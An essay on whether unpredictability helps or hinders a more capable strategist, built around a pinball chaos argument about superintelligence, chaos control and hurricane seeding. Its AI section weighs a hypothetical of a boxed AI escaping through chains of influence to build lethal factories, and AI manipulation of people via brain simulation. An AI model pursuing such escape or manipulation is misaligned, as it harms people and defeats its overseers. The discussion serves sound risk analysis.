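# Does unpredictability narrow or widen the advantage of a smarter strategist?

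## The dispute, set out with a game of pinball

Nobody can predict wars, markets, storms or elections far ahead. A better planner normally expects to beat a worse one, but planning depends on foresight, and it is unclear what advantage the better planner keeps when foresight fails. On the *narrowing view*, unpredictability shrinks the gap between more and less capable competitors because every plan fails, clever or crude. On the *widening view*, it enlarges the gap because the more capable competitor finds and exploits small openings and recovers faster from surprises.

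People argue the point most directly over superhuman artificial intelligence. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) ask whether a mind with unlimited memory and computing power, constrained only by the laws of physics, would outperform humans at nearly everything. They think it would not in some domains, because no mind could predict what happens there. Their critics reply that a strategist's job is to steer events, which often takes much less foresight than the argument assumes. Much of this exchange has been about a pinball table.

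### What counts as an advantage

"Advantage" can mean a higher chance of winning, a larger average payoff, or a higher ceiling on performance (the best result any player could reach). Unpredictability can raise one of these while lowering another.

Suppose one pinball player averages 110 points a game and another averages 100, with each player's scores scattered around the average in a bell curve. If the standard deviation (the typical size of the scatter) is 5 points, the better player wins about 92 games in 100. If it is 50 points, the better player wins only about 56. The greater scatter reduces the better player's advantage in games won, but the average lead is still 10 points. If a match is decided by total points over a hundred games, the better player wins about 92 per cent of matches even with the larger standard deviation.

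AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a companion page by the same two authors, uses three games to illustrate a separate matter, the ceiling on performance. Children learn to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so a genius can do no better than an ordinary adult. In chess the ceiling is far above the best human, and computers have outplayed the human champion since 1997. In pinball, the authors argue, planning the next move becomes impossible once the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns to the player, so the ceiling is low for everyone.

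A low limit on how far anyone can see ahead does not settle who wins. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper on the narrowing side, describes an experiment in which the chess program Stockfish searched 100 mid-game positions to different depths. Once a search had covered roughly half a million board positions, doubling it changed the chosen move only about 5 per cent of the time, so further searching seems to bring little improvement. Yet the same paper estimates that a player who finds a better move 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 per cent of games. It gives no derivation for the figure, but the direction is surely right, because that player would make about two better moves in a forty-move game. The paper's conclusion that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people applies to how far they see ahead,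 not how often they win.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Chaos, in the technical sense, is the behaviour of a system that follows fixed rules but in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. This can happen without any randomness. The average rate of growth is the *Lyapunov exponent*, written λ. *Lyapunov exponents*, a set of course notes from UC Santa Cruz, defines a system as chaotic if its motion stays within bounds and at least one of its Lyapunov exponents is positive. The definition requires bounds because exponential growth in errors doesn't by itself make a system hard to predict. Two savings accounts with slightly different deposits also drift apart exponentially, but they are easy to predict because the balance grows as fast as the error. In a bounded system, the error keeps growing until it is as large as the quantity being forecast, and the forecast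 becomes worthless.

The time this takes is the *prediction horizon*. If the starting error is $\delta_0$, then after a time $t$ it has grown to about

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0 \, e^{\lambda t}.$$

Call the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate $\Delta$. Setting $\delta(T) = \Delta$ and solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

The view that unpredictability narrows the advantage rests on that logarithm. Cutting the starting error to a tenth adds 2.3/λ to the horizon. Cutting it to a tenth again is usually much harder but adds only the same amount. Heninger and Johnson describe this as logarithmic returns on better measurement, meaning that effort must grow exponentially for the horizon to grow linearly.

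*Limits of the Technological Singularity* works through an example. Take a number, square it, subtract 1.9, and repeat once a second, treating the result as the position of an object in metres. Start at 0.5, and suppose the measurement of that starting point is off by one ångström, a ten-billionth of a metre and about the width of an atom. The forecast then holds for 49 seconds before it goes badly wrong. With a measurement a million times finer, it holds for 74 seconds. Measuring to the Planck length, which the paper takes as the smallest measurable length, makes the forecast hold for only a little over three times as long as it did at one ångström. In an example of three bodies moving under gravity, the same improvement makes it hold 5.6 times as long. Li and Ding (2011), in *Relationship between the predictability limit and initial error in chaotic systems*, found the same straight-line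 relation between how long a forecast holds and the logarithm of the starting error in two standard test systems, one of them a simplified model of the atmosphere.

For two competitors facing the same system, with starting errors $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$, the formula gives the lead of the more precise one, A, as

$$T_A - T_B = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\delta_B}{\delta_A}.$$

The more chaotic the system, the larger λ and the shorter the lead, which is the narrowing view in its simplest form. But λ cancels out of the ratio between the two horizons. A forecaster who sees twice as far as a rival in a mildly chaotic system also sees twice as far in a strongly chaotic one, though both see less far than before. Whether the difference or the ratio matters depends on the use. Someone who needs three days to evacuate a city cares about the difference in days, and gains nothing from seeing two hours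 ahead when everyone else sees one.

The formula is an idealisation, and its weaknesses do not all favour the same side. *Localized Lyapunov exponents and the prediction of predictability* points out that Lyapunov exponents strictly describe only infinitesimally small errors, which never limit a forecast. Kennel, Abarbanel and Sidorowich add in *Prediction Errors and Local Lyapunov Exponents* that errors grow at very different rates in different parts of the same system, so λ averages over calm and wild regions. This favours a capable player, who may be able to tell the two apart and stay in the calm ones.

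Other complications make the limit harsher. In weather, small eddies disturb larger ones faster than the large ones disturb themselves. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* recounts the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's 1969 argument. If a forecasting model is good for 7 days, halving the size of its grid boxes might add three and a half days, halving them again less than two, and so on. The sum 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) never passes 14 days, however fine the grid. The forecaster's equations are also never quite right. NOAA's *Study showing how small errors in observations and models can impact predictability* reports that even in a very simple system, the slightest error in one parameter ends the gains from better starting measurements. Better models can then improve forecasts more than better instruments, and intelligence might help a great deal in building them.

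All of this concerns exact forecasts. *Lyapunov exponents* (2022), a short explainer, says that chaotic systems allow exact predictions in the short run and statistical ones in the long run. A casino, for example, makes money from roulette without forecasting a single spin. Heninger and Johnson accept that statistical prediction works for the simpler kinds of chaos, and allow that a superintelligence could be better at it than people are. They also describe systems where even statistical prediction fails, because the pattern of motion shifts unpredictably over time or because the system settles into different patterns depending on how it starts.

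### Twelve bounces

Physicists have long used pinball to teach chaos. *Overture*, the opening chapter of the textbook ChaosBook, introduces most of its concepts through the game. In *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) used the example to make an argument about intelligence.

His table is simpler than a real one. It has three round disks in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and a ball that loses no speed when it bounces off them. The player tries to launch the ball so that it bounces between the disks for as long as possible. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 centimetres.

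Now follow two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance $db$ apart. Both strike the same disk, but because the disk is curved they strike it at slightly different angles. If θ is the angle at which a ball meets the surface, its distance off centre is $b = R \sin\theta$, so the two angles differ by $d\theta = db / (R \cos\theta)$. A bounce turns a ball's path by 2θ, which means that the two balls leave the disk along lines that open at an angle of $2\,d\theta$. They travel at least the distance L before reaching another disk, and by then they are at least this far apart:

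$$2L \, d\theta = \frac{2L}{R \cos\theta}\, db \;\geq\; \frac{2L}{R}\, db = 5 \, db.$$

So the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. The true growth is faster, because most bounces are not head-on and Heninger leaves out the error in the ball's direction. At fivefold per bounce, an error the size of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, grows by a factor of $5^{12}$, about 244 million, in 12 bounces, reaching 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hit the next disk squarely, a ball that started an atom's width away would miss it.

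In the formula, λ is ln 5, or about 1.61 per bounce. If the tolerated error is 2 centimetres, the horizons for different starting errors are as follows.

| Starting error | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre (a small bacterium) | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometre (an atom) | 11.9 |

Measuring a thousand times more accurately lets one predict about 4.3 more bounces, whatever the initial accuracy. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence with finer cameras and better machining might beat people at predicting the ball after 8 bounces, which would take an accuracy of about 50 nanometres. He thinks it can do no better than anyone else past 12 bounces.

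The figure of 12 is less certain than he suggests. He appeals to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which fixing the ball's position more tightly makes its velocity less certain. But for an 80-gram steel ball moving at about a metre a second, that trade-off matters only at scales far smaller than an atom, and a rough estimate with the same formula puts the quantum limit nearer 22 bounces. The practical obstacle at the atomic scale is that the atoms in the ball and disks jiggle. If anything, correcting the number helps his argument, because precision more than ten million times finer than an atom's width would add only about ten predictable bounces.

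### The reply: nobody has to predict the ball

Heninger acknowledges that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores many points and returns the ball to the flippers. They avoid the parts of the table where the ball moves chaotically. He argues that this supports his thesis, because chaos limits how good players can get, and they improve by building skill where the world is more predictable.

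His critics read the same passage as a refutation. They accept the geometry but reject his conclusion, because the calculation assumes that nobody touches the ball after it leaves the launcher. We would learn just as little about the scores a person or a machine could reach if the result were 13 bounces, or 1,200. A player who catches the ball after every bounce or two only has to predict that far ahead, and an accuracy of a millimetre is enough for that. One critic claims that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, limited mainly by fatigue. The critic cites no record, so the claim deserves caution, but the twelve-bounce calculation doesn't rule it out.

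In an extreme case, an agent has two buttons. One starts a process that nobody can predict even a single step ahead, and the other gives the largest possible reward. The best policy is to press the reward button every time, which requires no knowledge of the unpredictable process. So the fact that part of a world is unpredictable doesn't by itself imply that an agent's performance in that world is limited.

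The critics also object that a player who cared only about the score would not stick to playing the game as intended, and might drag the ball with a magnet or open the cabinet and change the settings. AI Impacts concedes that people can sometimes engineer the chaos out of a system or make it irrelevant to their goals. Physicists can also hold some chaotic systems steady without a long forecast by using feedback, which means choosing each small, quick correction from a fresh observation of the system.

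I think the critics are right that Heninger's inference fails, but they have refuted less than some of them suppose. His claim that without prediction nobody can plan a strategy that performs consistently well is false as stated, and his own account of professional play shows why. The critics have not refuted his weaker claim that contact with the chaos still makes even the best player do somewhat worse.

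### What would make a ceiling

A toy model helps clarify what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that on each shot a player has probability $s$ of losing the ball through a mistake and probability $q$ of losing it to a bounce that no player could have foreseen or recovered from. The ball then lasts $1/(s+q)$ shots on average.

Let $q$ be 1 per cent. A novice with $s$ at 9 per cent lasts 10 shots, an expert with $s$ at 1 per cent lasts 50, and a perfect player lasts 100. Without the unavoidable losses, the novice would last 11 shots, the expert 100, and the perfect player for ever. Uncontrollable chaos has cut the expert's lead over the novice from ninefold to fivefold and limited how long even a perfect player can last. This is the narrowing view, and it is correct within the model.

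A different kind of surprise can widen the gap between players. Two players who each have a 1 per cent chance of losing the ball on an ordinary shot will both last 100 shots on average if nothing unexpected happens. But suppose one shot in ten takes an unexpected bounce, after which the better player saves the ball nine times in ten and the weaker player only half the time. The better player now loses the ball on about 2 per cent of shots and lasts about 50, while the weaker one loses it on about 6 per cent and lasts about 17. Unpredictability has made both players worse, but the better one now lasts three times as long as the other. The widening view, too, is therefore correct within its own model.

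So the effect of unpredictability on a better player's advantage depends largely on whether a surprise leaves the player time and means to respond, and on how much skill helps with the response. It also depends on whether a better player can reduce $q$ by keeping the ball away from places where unsavable bounces happen, as professionals do. Heninger's calculation measures none of these quantities, and his critics have not measured them either.

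### From the table to superhuman AI

The chaos argument does rule out one kind of story about AI. In AI Impacts' example, an AI confined to a box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This sets off a chain of events, too intricate for any human to follow, that ends in factories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain from the start, because somewhere along the way it would pass through a process that amplifies tiny uncertainties. AI Impacts adds that few people base their worries on such a story. The argument does not apply in the same way to an AI that could watch what happened and intervene again along the way.

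AI Impacts extends the argument to the human brain. It says that chaos in networks of neurons typically makes detailed predictions impossible in less than a second, so even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original. A superintelligence therefore could not manipulate a person by rehearsing the conversation on an exact simulation. This seems right, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because human swindlers do well without simulating anyone's neurons. AI Impacts also grants that parts of the brain may not behave chaotically at all, and that behaviour can be statistically predictable even when its details are not.

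The broadest objection, which its proponents sum up with the slogan that chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence, is that the pessimistic argument proves too much. The argument is that reaching goals takes planning, planning takes prediction, chaos is common, and chaos defeats prediction, so a superintelligence could not achieve much. The same steps would show that humans could not achieve much either, yet humans farm, cross oceans and have walked on the Moon.

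Nobody has made the case that humans have already found most of the world's regularities and that a cleverer mind would meet mainly chaos. A defender who gave this answer would have to allow for the further progress that people expect of themselves, and rule out every way of going around a chaotic system or altering it. The objection defeats the strong version of the argument, but Heninger and Johnson hold a somewhat weaker one. They never said that intelligence becomes useless, only that it brings diminishing returns in chaotic systems, and they say that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room above human ability.

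The objection also doesn't show how much regularity is left to find. Some people in the debate point to limits that have little to do with chaos, such as missing information or a lack of tools. An average Go player given enough extra stones at the start will beat even a perfect opponent. This shows that skill can overcome only a limited disadvantage, but not how large a starting advantage humanity has.

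*Applications of Chaos* (2024) argues that calling a system chaotic is also useful in practice, because it rules out many proposed solutions and so saves engineers time and money. It grants, though, that nobody can ever be certain that a physical system is chaotic rather than misunderstood. Heninger's critics doubt even this practical use. They suspect that people invoke chaos theory, like other famous impossibility theorems, to win arguments about problems that somebody could in fact solve. Their favourite example, pinball, is a fair one.

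The two camps disagree less about the size of the gap than their tone suggests. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that humans with narrow AI tools could hold their own against a superintelligence over the long term, and AI Impacts finds this unlikely. In its view, chaos makes the difference in skill smaller than one might expect, but not close to zero. The critics have shown that skill can help a great deal when there is a safe ramp to aim for. They have not shown how much it helps in a contest without such a ramp, or in one where an opponent is trying to keep the ball away from the ramp.

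## Holding a chaotic system steady with small corrections

Good pinball players rely on feedback instead of long forecasts, and physicists have developed the same approach into a general method. Since 1990 they have used it to make chaotic machines run in a regular pattern, with pushes far too weak to change the machines. Weak pushes are enough because the growth of small errors, which ruins forecasts, also gives a well-chosen push a large effect.

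### Regular motions inside an irregular one

Left alone, most driven systems settle into a limited set of states called an *attractor*. A pendulum clock's attractor is a single repeated swing. A chaotic system never settles into repetition, but its attractor contains infinitely many motions, called *unstable periodic orbits*, that would repeat forever if the system hit one of them exactly. A pencil balanced on its point is similarly unstable. It would stay up if it stood perfectly straight, but the slightest lean grows until it falls.

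According to Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, a chaotic system shadows one such orbit for a while, drifts away and then picks up another. If it runs for long enough, it comes as close as one likes to every one of them. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, proposed to catch the system as it passes. The procedure goes like this:

1. Record some measurable quantity for a long time, with a snapshot once per cycle. Near-repeats in the record reveal the unstable periodic orbits.
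2. Choose the orbit that gives the best performance.
3. Measure how fast nearby states move away from that orbit, and how far the orbit shifts after a slight change to some adjustable setting, such as a voltage.
4. Do nothing until the system happens to come close to the orbit.
5. Change the setting slightly, so that the next state lands on the orbit or on a path that leads into it. Then observe again and repeat.

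The controller doesn't need to know the equations that govern the system. In systems with several dimensions, an orbit typically attracts nearby states along some directions and repels them along others. The controller only has to cancel the deviation along the repelling directions, because the system's own motion shrinks the rest.

Ott and colleagues argue that chaos can be an asset. Small nudges can shift a stable cycle only slightly, so the owner of a machine with a stable cycle must accept roughly the performance it gives. The owner of a chaotic machine can choose among many cycles and switch between them without rebuilding the machine. This fits the view that unpredictability widens a smarter strategist's advantage, because only an owner who can find the cycles and work out the nudges can benefit from the choice.

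### A worked example

The *logistic map* is a textbook model of a population with a limited food supply. If $x$ is this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one, next year's is

$$x' = r\,x\,(1-x),$$

where $r$ sets the rate of growth. At $r = 3.9$ the population jumps about chaotically. It would stay the same from year to year only at the fixed point $x^* = 1 - 1/r$, about 0.744, which is the simplest of the map's unstable periodic orbits. (The next simplest alternates between 0.359 and 0.897.) The slope of the map at the fixed point is $2 - r = -1.9$, so a small deviation nearly doubles at every step and switches sides.

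Now let a controller adjust $r$ a little at each step. Near the fixed point, a change of $\delta r$ moves the next state by $x^*(1-x^*)\,\delta r$, or about $0.19\,\delta r$. To cancel the deviation, the controller needs

$$0.19\,\delta r = 1.9\,(x - x^*), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta r \approx 10\,(x - x^*).$$

Boccaletti and colleagues derive the general form of this rule and illustrate it at $r = 3.8$. If $r$ may move by at most 0.05, the rule works only while $x$ is within about 0.005 of the fixed point. Suppose the population reaches 0.7466, which is 0.003 too high.

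| Step | $x$ without correction | $x$ with correction | $r$ used in the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7466 | 0.7466 | 3.9299 |
| 1 | 0.7379 | 0.7435 | 3.8992 |
| 2 | 0.7544 | 0.7436 | 3.9000 |
| 3 | 0.7227 | 0.7436 | 3.9000 |
| 5 | 0.6657 | 0.7436 | 3.9000 |
| 7 | 0.4471 | 0.7436 | 3.9000 |

A single change of less than 1 per cent in $r$ removes nearly all of the deviation, and later corrections shrink almost to zero. Without any correction, the population is swinging wildly again within seven steps.

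The controller also works with fairly crude measurements. It can hold the population near the fixed point indefinitely if its measurements of $x$ are never off by more than about 0.0017. A forecaster with equally crude measurements and a perfect model would lose track of the population after about a dozen steps.

The drawback is the wait before control can begin. Control works only in a strip about a hundredth as wide as the range over which the population wanders, so the population takes roughly a hundred steps to reach it. Halving the largest permitted nudge doubles the wait. In two dimensions, the wait grows a little faster as the nudges shrink. Ott and colleagues tested this on the Hénon map, a standard two-dimensional example of chaos, by timing 128 random starts at each of several nudge sizes. The average wait followed the power law they had predicted, with some scatter. At the settings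 they used, their formula implies that making the nudges ten times smaller makes the wait about 15 times as long.

### Doing without a model, and doing without the wait

In 1992 the physicist Kęstutis Pyragas proposed a method that needs even less knowledge, because the controller has to know the period of the target orbit but not its location. The controller compares the present state with the state one period earlier and pushes in proportion to the difference. Boccaletti and colleagues explain that both the difference and the push vanish once the system repeats itself.

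This method also works on the logistic map. Adding 0.6 times the latest change in $x$ to each new state makes small deviations from the fixed point shrink by roughly a fifth per step, even though the controller doesn't know where the fixed point is. Any multiple between 0.45 and 1 works. Solving the equation for small deviations shows that this simple version fails if, without control, they would grow more than threefold per step or grow without switching sides. A controller who knows the orbit and its growth factor can still correct them in those cases, given accurate enough measurements and a strong enough push. Knowing the model therefore adds little in mild chaos, but in stronger chaos it can determine whether control works at all.

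Knowledge of the system also shortens the wait for it to come near the desired state. *Targeting* means choosing small nudges while the system is still far away, so that its sensitivity to small changes carries it there. *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990) introduced a method that does this with a single small change to one setting, and found it effective even with slight noise or slight errors in the model. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the ‘‘butterfly effect’’) to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reported the first experimental confirmation.

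Targeting can greatly shorten the wait for a chaotic system to reach a chosen target. Macau and Grebogi (2008), in *Controlling Chaos*, a handbook chapter that shares its title with the 1990 paper, explain that without targeting the wait grows as $\varepsilon^{-D}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the target and $D$ is roughly the number of dimensions over which the attractor spreads. For a target a hundredth as wide as the attractor, the wait is around a hundred steps in one dimension and ten billion in five. With targeting, it typically grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. In the worked map, where small differences grow on average by a factor of about 1.6 per step, a target a tenth as wide would take only about five more steps to reach.

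Simulations support this. Wang, Feng and colleagues steered the Hénon map from the origin to its fixed point in nine steps, with nudges of at most 0.01 (*Optimal targeting of nonlinear chaotic systems using a novel evolutionary computing strategy*, 2016). *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992) gives an example in which the wait to reach a stationary state falls from $10^{10}$ time units to about 10.

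The logarithm that makes long forecasts so difficult works in the strategist's favour here. A controller who steers the system toward a target must forecast the steps in between, and so benefits from a better model and finer instruments in a way that a controller who merely waits cannot. The size of the benefit depends on the dimension. In the one-dimensional map, waiting takes a hundred steps and may be an adequate substitute for skill, but in five dimensions it is not.

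### From ribbons to a comet

Within months of the 1990 proposal, experimenters had tried it on a magnetoelastic ribbon, a thin strip whose stiffness changes in a magnetic field and which sways chaotically when the field varies in a suitable way. They held the ribbon to a motion that repeated every cycle or every second cycle, and switched between the two at will, by slightly adjusting a single setting. They did this without any equations for the ribbon. Boccaletti and colleagues list successes with a solid-state laser, electronic circuits, an oscillating chemical reaction and convection in a fluid. Other teams applied related techniques to a rabbit's heart and to a slice of hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory.

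Steadying an irregular heartbeat or the firing of neurons with small corrections does not prove that the living tissue was chaotic, because the same corrections will steady an unstable balance that random noise keeps disturbing. These experiments may therefore not have controlled chaos, but they are still relevant to the dispute over strategy because the feedback worked without a long forecast.

More importantly, nearly all these systems were small, and the experimenters could observe and adjust them as often as they liked. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues called the control of patterns spread out in space an open question. They had in mind turbulence and cardiac fibrillation, in which many parts of a system behave irregularly at once.

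An example from spaceflight came well before the theory. The ISEE-3 probe, launched in 1978, measured the solar wind from L1, a point where the gravity of the Earth and the Sun lets a spacecraft keep pace with the Earth. A spacecraft drifts away from L1 unless its operators correct its course. ISEE-3 did not carry enough fuel to reach a comet directly, but the flight planner Robert Farquhar realised that the same instability would let a small push send it somewhere quite different.

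According to NASA, ISEE-3 began to leave its station in June 1982, and in August the agency agreed to send it to Comet Giacobini–Zinner. The probe then made some fifteen engine burns and five passes by the Moon. The last pass, on 22 December 1983, took it about 120 kilometres above the lunar surface. As eoPortal's *ISEE-3* recounts, these swingbys and small manoeuvres sent the probe out of the Earth–Moon system, and in 1985 it became the first spacecraft to fly past a comet.

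ISEE-3's planners computed a route in advance and corrected it along the way, rather than using Ott and colleagues' method. They could do this because errors in space grow over weeks and the relevant forces are known very precisely. A team without the skill to compute the route would never have reached the comet, even with the same probe and fuel. The approach was effectively targeting, and later researchers have designed such routes deliberately. *Using chaos to guide a spacecraft to the Moon* describes a method that searches a large set of possible paths for the one that passes closest to the gaps in certain natural barriers, then uses small pushes to take the craft through.

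### How much a controller has to know

Feedback replaces one very precise measurement with a stream of rough ones. Control theorists have worked out how rough they may be.

Suppose that the controller of the logistic map knows only that the population lies somewhere in an interval of width $w$ near the fixed point. One step later the interval has stretched to $1.9w$. The controller then receives one bit of information, such as whether the population is in the upper half of the interval, which halves the width to $0.95w$. If this repeats every step, the uncertainty falls by 5 per cent each time and the controller can hold the population steady. If deviations grew by a factor of 2.1 instead, one bit would leave an interval of $1.05w$, and the uncertainty would keep growing until the corrections were useless.

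The *data-rate theorem* generalises this argument. If small deviations in the various directions grow or shrink by factors $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$ per step, a controller can hold the system only if it receives more than

$$R = \sum_{|\lambda_i| > 1} \log_2 |\lambda_i|$$

bits per step. Directions in which deviations shrink cost nothing. The worked map needs 0.93 bits per step, and a pinball table on which errors grow fivefold needs about 2.3 bits per bounce. No cleverness in choosing the corrections can make up for missing bits.

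Forecasting a hundred bounces on that table requires about 232 extra bits of precision before launch, which means measuring the ball's position about $10^{70}$ times more finely than the forecast has to be. A player who instead gets 2.3 bits at every bounce receives the same total information, but never needs a measurement much finer than a fifth of the error they can tolerate.

The theorem limits how fast a system's deviations can grow before a competitor loses control of it. If one competitor receives two bits per step and the other three, the first can control a system whose deviations grow up to fourfold per step, and the second can control one whose deviations grow up to eightfold.

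| Growth per step | Bits needed | Controller with 2 bits | Controller with 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 0.9 | holds | holds |
| 5-fold | 2.3 | fails | holds |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | fails | fails |

As the system becomes more unstable, the gap between the two first widens and then closes. The widening view fits the middle row, and the narrowing view fits the change from there to the bottom row. Which view applies to a real contest depends on where the competitors stand relative to the threshold, which neither side usually asks about.

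Some thresholds are so low that everyone meets them. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth–Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (Slíz, Süli and Kovács, 2015) gives a timescale of about 23 days for the instability at L1. If that is the time in which a deviation grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, the theorem requires less than 1.5 bits of information every 23 days. Any space agency can supply that, so a much cleverer one would gain no advantage in this respect.

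The theorem is about information, which isn't the same as intelligence. A smarter controller may extract more bits from the same camera because it knows better what to look for, but a less intelligent one with a better camera could still outperform it.

### What defeats a controller

The theorem leaves out several things that can make real controllers fail, including random noise. Suppose noise shifts the population in the worked map after each correction. As long as every shift is smaller than 0.005, the population stays inside the strip and the next correction can correct the shift. Ott and colleagues derive this condition for bounded noise. The method is useless if larger shifts are frequent, but if they are rare, the system alternates between long regular spells and bursts of chaos, as Ott and colleagues saw in simulations of the Hénon map over 1,500 steps.

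Delay reduces the noise a controller can tolerate. In the worked example, a controller acting on information one step old can tolerate kicks of only about 0.0026, and each further step of delay divides that limit by 1.9. The controller has to rely on a forecast during the delay, so the prediction horizon matters again.

*Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2016) uses balancing a stick on a palm as an example of feedback. By its equation, a small lean in a stick of length $L$ with its weight at the top grows at the rate $\sqrt{g/L}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If a person takes a fifth of a second to react, the lean of a one-metre stick almost doubles in that time, while the lean of an 18-centimetre pencil more than quadruples. Most people can learn to balance a broomstick on a palm, but hardly anyone can balance a pencil. A machine that reacted ten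 times faster would have little trouble with either, so its advantage over people would show only with the pencil.

Several unstable directions make the task even harder. Each adds to the required data rate, and a single adjustable setting has to control them all. Chanfreau and Lyyjynen (1999), in *Viewing the Efficiency of Chaos Control*, stabilised systems including three coupled logistic maps with two unstable directions. In some of their cases, the region in which control worked was so small or narrow that they recommend special care or targeting first. Targeting can overcome this problem, at least in small systems. In a simulated rotor with two unstable directions, it cut the typical wait from 10,000 steps or more to an average of about 12.

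A controller also needs enough room to adjust the system. The strip around the fixed point in the worked map is narrow only because $r$ may move so little. Chanfreau and Lyyjynen show that a controller who can change one setting of the Hénon map without limit can bring the map to its fixed point from anywhere within one horizontal unit of that point, which covers a good part of the attractor. The adjustment must also act in the right direction. Boccaletti and colleagues note that small nudges cannot control a fixed point if changing the setting moves that point at right angles to the direction that matters.

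Slíz and colleagues wanted to keep a spacecraft near L5, a point that forms an equal-sided triangle with the Earth and the Moon. In their simulations, the Sun's pull makes the motion there chaotic, and an uncontrolled craft leaves after about 300 days. The method of Ott and colleagues would have required adjusting the mass of the Earth, the Moon or the Sun, so Slíz and colleagues added a small thrust instead. Without an engine, they could not have used their understanding of the system to keep the craft in place. After dozens of trials, they found that about a month of gentle acceleration, beginning on day 66, was enough. Braking never worked in their tests, and the thrust had to start well before the craft began to escape.

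According to Liu and Barabási, controlling a larger system typically requires an accurate map of how its parts interact, a description of the laws they follow and a way to influence some of them. For most complex systems, people still lack at least one of these, although Liu and Barabási think that many basic problems of control can be solved without every detail. Greater intelligence might supply the map and the laws, but it does not by itself supply the means of influence, and steering a storm would require a great deal of influence.

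### A rival who only wants to spoil

An opponent could deliberately create the kind of noise that arises by accident in a laboratory. Ott and colleagues do not consider this, so what follows is an inference from the arithmetic of the worked map.

Suppose a rival can kick the population up or down once per step, after the controller has acted, and wants only to keep it away from the fixed point. A kick of a little more than 0.005 in either direction takes a steady population out of the strip. Under the original rule, the controller then switches off and waits around a hundred steps for the next chance to act. The rival doesn't need to know the current population, the value of $r$ or the position of the fixed point.

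A controller that kept pushing at full strength outside the strip could recover from a single kick of up to about 0.01. Repeated kicks above 0.005 would still drive the population out, even in random directions, because a run of them would eventually push it the wrong way. The controller needs a steady supply of information to maintain a state that an opponent can disrupt with almost none.

Spoiling takes some force, but less than steering. The controller's largest nudge moves the next state by about 0.0095. The rival needs slightly more than that figure divided by the growth factor of 1.9, or just over 0.005. The same division applies to other growth factors, so if deviations grow fivefold between corrections, a rival with a little over a fifth of the controller's strength can ruin the result. Here more chaos favours the weaker and more ignorant side, which may be the best argument from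 the control of chaos that unpredictability narrows a smarter strategist's advantage.

A capable controller can respond by finding a way to push the system harder, blocking the rival's access to it, or correcting more often. Correcting twice as often reduces the growth of deviations between corrections from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold. If correction were continuous, the rival would have to push as hard as the controller does.

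A controller can also recover faster. If an effective kick arrives every hundred steps on average, a controller who waits a hundred steps for the population to return holds it about half the time. If targeting cuts the recovery to ten steps, the controller holds it about 90 per cent of the time against the same interference.

The spoiler's advantage also depends on having a modest goal. Blind kicks leave the population wandering over the whole attractor, which is enough for a rival who only wants the controller to fail. A rival who wanted to hold the population on a different orbit would have to find that orbit, then observe and correct the population, and so would need a steady supply of information, like the controller.

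## Proposals to steer storms with small interventions

Someone trying to control the weather faces no opponent who would undo their work. But the atmosphere is vastly larger than anything physicists have held steady in a laboratory, and it has no control setting to adjust. People have still tried to weaken storms since the 1940s. The first attempts relied on a theory of how hurricanes work, while newer proposals rely on chaos. If small disturbances grow, a well-chosen one might weaken or divert a storm with little effort. Choosing it would take a good forecaster, so if these proposals work, the atmosphere's unpredictability gives more skilled forecasters an advantage.

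### Seeding hurricanes

In October 1947, American researchers dropped about 86 kilograms of dry ice into an Atlantic hurricane. The storm later came ashore in Georgia and South Carolina, and the seeding led to a lawsuit. Meteorologists replied that a hurricane in 1906 had followed nearly the same path, and that the 1947 storm had begun to turn before the seeding.

Researchers tried again in September 1961, this time dropping silver iodide into Hurricane Esther. On the first day they seeded the eyewall, the ring of tall thunderstorms around the eye, and the strongest winds fell by about 10 per cent over two hours. On the second day the silver iodide fell outside the eyewall and the winds did not weaken. The following year the US Navy and the Department of Commerce set up Project STORMFURY to continue the work.

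Silver iodide makes supercooled water, which is still liquid below its freezing point, freeze and release heat. The project's theory was that this heat would strengthen the clouds just outside the eyewall until they formed a wider ring that replaced it. Air that moves out to a wider circle slows down, as a spinning skater does with outstretched arms, so the strongest winds would weaken.

STORMFURY seeded only three hurricanes, in 1963, 1969 and 1971. Winds fell after some of the flights, but the theory behind the seeding lost support in the 1980s. Most hurricanes turned out to contain too little supercooled water for seeding to work, and unseeded hurricanes also grew wider eyewalls. Researchers could not tell the effects of seeding from natural changes, and the project closed in the early 1980s.

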